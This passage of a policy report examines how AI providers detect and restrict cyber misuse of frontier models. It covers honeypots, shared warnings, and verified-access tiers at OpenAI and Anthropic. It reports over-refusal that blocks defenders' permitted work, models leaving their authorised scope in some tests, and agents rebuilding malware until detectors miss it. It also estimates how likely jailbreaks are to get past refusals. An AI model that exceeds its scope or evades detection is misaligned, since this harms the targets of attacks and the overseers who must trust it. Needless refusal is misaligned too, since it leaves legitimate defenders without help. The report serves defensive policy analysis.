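Even an instant ban has no effect on an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that detection should therefore also happen on the networks that agents pass through and at the organisations they attack. Their second reason is that when an attack uses several models and companies, no single provider sees enough of it to recognise it reliably.

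Victims' records can show activity that an AI provider misses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated two AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America by examining the intrusions. The targets of one included a transport organisation, Mexican ministries and water utilities. An investigator at the target can see commands and stolen files whichever model the attacker used, but usually can't see the prompts that would explain them. Providers and investigators would both benefit from combining their evidence.

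One of the five measures Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose is an agent ID, a credential attached to an agent's traffic that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could verify cryptographically. Attackers would have no reason to identify themselves honestly, but a company that expects IDs could treat agents without one as suspicious. That would be useful only once most legitimate agents carry an ID, and criminals could steal IDs just as they steal API keys.

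They also recommend honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can study them. A server full of invented payroll data has no legitimate users, so attacks should make up a far larger share of its visits than of a provider's traffic. The low base rate of attacks, which makes other monitors imprecise, is therefore much less of a problem. Researchers, search engines and ordinary scanning tools can still set off false alarms, and a more capable agent may learn to recognise the decoy and leave.

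The third proposal is to use AI to sort and interpret alerts, because a human team couldn't keep up with agents that attack thousands of organisations at once. Such a system would need regular testing against new attacks, since defenders can't rely for long on a fixed pattern if attackers can test against it automatically. For example, a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

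The last two proposals are for providers to report attacks in a standard format and for a new international body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, to combine reports from AI companies, cloud providers and others. A standardized warning could reach another provider's monitor within minutes, whereas an investigator may need days to write a report. Such quick warnings could stop a banned attacker from switching to another provider's model.

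The exchange could also spread mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly flagged a researcher and other companies automatically closed that person's accounts, the researcher could lose access to every major model. The companies' decisions would look like independent confirmation even though they all relied on the same flag. The exchange would need to record where each warning came from, let members withdraw it after a successful appeal, and require them to check their own evidence before they ban anyone.

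## Verified access to models with advanced cyber capability

With verified access, a provider gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This works earlier than bans and shared warnings, which help only after somebody has noticed an attack. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used this approach for the cyber skills of their most capable models.

One reason to verify users before giving them access is that defenders and attackers send the same requests, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

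The other reason is speed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos needed 31 minutes to write code that exploits a known weakness in the core of Windows. OpenAI's procedures for its own agents allow up to an hour to alert staff and check the alarm, so the exploit could be finished before a person decided to stop the session.

### From High to Critical in seven months

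Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model rated High for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it plans no release.

OpenAI's models were approaching these thresholds quickly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that their success rate on security exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in July, has the same rating. OpenAI found that Sol could discover vulnerabilities and write parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened (well-protected) target by itself.

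A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and turn them into working exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had crossed this threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built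 a second test from 20 newer browser flaws, and Astra used two further previously unknown flaws while solving it.

### What each level of access allows

OpenAI's first system mainly affected users who looked suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company rerouted some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, and users could regain access to the model by joining the verified access programme. OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually later, because verification does not suit everyone. But for Astra it has again strengthened account-level checks. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky and gives its monitors more context about them, which should help catch misuse split across several requests.

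In April, OpenAI added more tiers and a specialised model for the highest tier. In August, it created two levels within its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for writing exploits and staging authorised attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates.

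OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

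Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed only the classifiers around Sol, and Sol itself still refused. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which the test does not cover. GPT-5.6-Cyber refused far less than Sol but did not consistently perform better. It did better on one exploit-writing test, but Sol did better on another when both had 300 turns. Sol was also better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

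The restricted model has since become more capable as well. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. By mid-November, access worked as follows:

| Access | Models and permissions |
|---|---|
| Standard | Astra with full safeguards |
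| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra generally keeps its standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

With standard access, Astra can review code for security flaws but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI had planned to extend Astra's advanced security functions to Blue after a first group of testers, but most Blue users are still waiting. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that more organisations and individual researchers are joining this early testing. In one test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra under Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's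 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

The design also relies on the public version continuing to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past Astra's own refusals. The real chance of getting help should be lower, because classifiers also check the exchange and repeated attempts may get the account flagged as risky. But a successful jailbreak would give an unverified user some of the capability that OpenAI reserves for approved users.

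### What OpenAI checks

Individuals who want Daybreak access must be at least 18, be in a supported region, have a paid plan and prove their identity. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that stores a sign-in secret that nobody can copy. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI requires all users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

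An identity check verifies who someone is, which is much easier than predicting what they will do. A consultant can prove their name and employer and then attack a company that never hired them. OpenAI also requires users to make a legal attestation that their work is authorised. This makes it easier to hold a dishonest user responsible, but it does not prevent the attack.

OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring approved users, and its classifiers and models can still block them. GPT-6 Cyber has extra controls. An organisation can use it through the API only from approved internet addresses, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain need a separate arrangement for safety processing.

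### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted organisations. The company began this arrangement with version 5 in June 2026 and continued it with 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* claims that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique offensive capabilities, and attributes this to its safeguards. The model still has the skills, so the claim is true only as long as the safeguards work. Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but Anthropic now lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing this is sensible because maintainers need to find flaws before they can fix them, though attackers can also search open-source code.

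Access to Mythos began in April with Project Glasswing, which gave an early version to a small group of organisations that secure widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this was meant to give them time to fix flaws before attackers obtained similar models. Anthropic has since made Mythos 5 available in its Claude Security product and plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

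The terms for Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to combine monitoring with confidentiality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces an alternative to the company's 30-day storage of prompts and answers, a system that will monitor data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some verified security customers with existing zero data retention can keep it. Security firms have good reasons to want zero retention, because their prompts may describe a client's unpatched flaws. However, if one of these accounts were misused, Anthropic's investigators might have no text to examine.

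Google has taken a similar approach. Shao reports that its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### What defenders gain

Verified access restricts even an agent that makes no mistakes, because the agent still needs an approved account to use GPT-6 Cyber. Forged documents alone should not be enough to get an account if the provider also requires a hardware key, a review of the organisation and a known internet address.

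Verified access also helps people who need the restricted skills for their work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attempt to write an exploit, so Hugging Face turned to open models. Advance approval might have prevented this.

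The potential benefit is large. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. With Sol, they had developed exploits for 166. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the Linux project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. A criminal group could afford many exploits at that price, which is a strong argument for restricting the model.

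Vetting reduces the number of attackers that a monitor has to find, but it also excludes some honest defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders, and the checks reject 95% of attackers and 10% of defenders. The provider approves five attackers and 8,910 defenders. It turns away 95 attackers and 990 defenders, or about ten defenders for every attacker.

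Monitoring the approved group is still difficult, because nearly everyone in it does work that resembles an attack. The Google probe described earlier wrongly flagged 11.5% of harmless security conversations. At that rate, if each approved defender held one conversation, the monitor would raise about 1,025 false alarms in a group with five attackers. A provider could review that many, but it would need reviewers who understand security work.

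### Who is left out, and who decides

OpenAI says it aims to use objective criteria and make access available to legitimate users of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Its rules only partly achieve this. A volunteer in an unsupported country who maintains important software cannot join the program, however good their reasons. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, which helps with the cost, but they still need approval.

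Applicants also have little protection against mistakes. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a rejection or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue because of a fault in its verification process, and told them that reapplying would not guarantee restored access. A large company with an account manager will probably resolve such a problem faster than an independent researcher.

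People without approval have to use models that may interrupt their work. One practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief US found that routine terms, such as the catalogue numbers of known flaws, often caused Fable 5 to pass questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of about 5%, but the practitioner's team saw a noticeably higher rate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that Astra's safeguards can also stop work unrelated to security. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

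Critics also object that private companies choose who receives these capabilities. In Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), Justin Beals, who heads the compliance company Strike Graph, supports a controlled release but argues that "opacity is not a security strategy." The providers also have a commercial interest in the choice. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, so it may have reason to favour large customers over researchers who bring in little money. Published criteria and an independent appeals process would make it easier to tell whether this happens.

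### Approved accounts in the wrong hands

An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. A hardware key protects well against stolen passwords, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or malware on a computer where the user has already signed in. It also does not protect against stolen API keys in the same way, because software uses them without a person present. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber should make a stolen API key much harder to use from any other address.

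The risk that at least one account will be stolen or deliberately misused grows with the number of approved users. If each account had an independent 0.1% chance of this per year, the annual risk would be about 5% for a programme with 50 accounts and over 99% for one with 5,000. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, so it has to plan for some misuse even if its checks are good. Giving most of them only Blue limits what a thief could do with a typical account.

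Verifying a user's identity does not control what the agent does. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within the approved scope in 94.49% of tests without special deployment instructions, so it left the scope in about one test in 18. GPT-6 Cyber left it in about one test in 1,400 without the instructions and never with them. This is a large improvement, but an honest consultant could still be responsible for an attack that nobody intended.

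### How long the capability stays scarce

Restricting access to a model keeps its cyber capabilities from attackers only until they can get them elsewhere. The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run a copy. The developer receives no prompts or tool calls from these copies, has no account to ban, and cannot recall them. Users can also modify the model so that it no longer refuses the requests it was trained to refuse.

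The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Astra, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because the estimate covers only two models and predates Astra. Success on test tasks also does not show how well a model would perform against a defended network, where attackers need reliable tools and enough computing power.

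For defenders, the lag matters only if they use the time to repair software:

time to spare = lag − time to find flaws − time to write fixes − time to install them

Suppose finding flaws, writing fixes and installing them take one, two and two months. Defenders would then finish two months before attackers have an equally capable open model if the lag is seven months, but a month too late if it is four. Faster discovery saves at most one month, so maintainers who write fixes and organisations that install them may need more help than researchers who look for flaws. OpenAI's Linux project shows the difficulty of getting flaws fixed. ETV Bharat reports that the company had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes while work on others continued, although The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had already patched everything.

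Attackers can already use open models that are less capable than Astra. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without guardrails. Refusing to help defenders with tasks that those models already do well brings little benefit.

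The lag could also grow if developers stop publishing their strongest models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of recent models. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek may withhold the weights of models at the frontier of a dangerous capability unless it finds a margin of safety in its own analysis.

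These decisions would keep advanced cyber capability scarce more effectively than refusals alone, because a user can remove a refusal more easily than add a skill the model never learned. But they do not affect models already released, and a single developer that keeps publishing could undo much of the benefit. Outsiders may also learn late how capable a new model is. The Bulgarian article cites an analysis that found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

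Providers could review each restriction when a comparable open-weight model appears. Refusals would still hinder attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run such a model, but they would no longer keep the capability from well-equipped groups, and they would continue to obstruct defenders' work.
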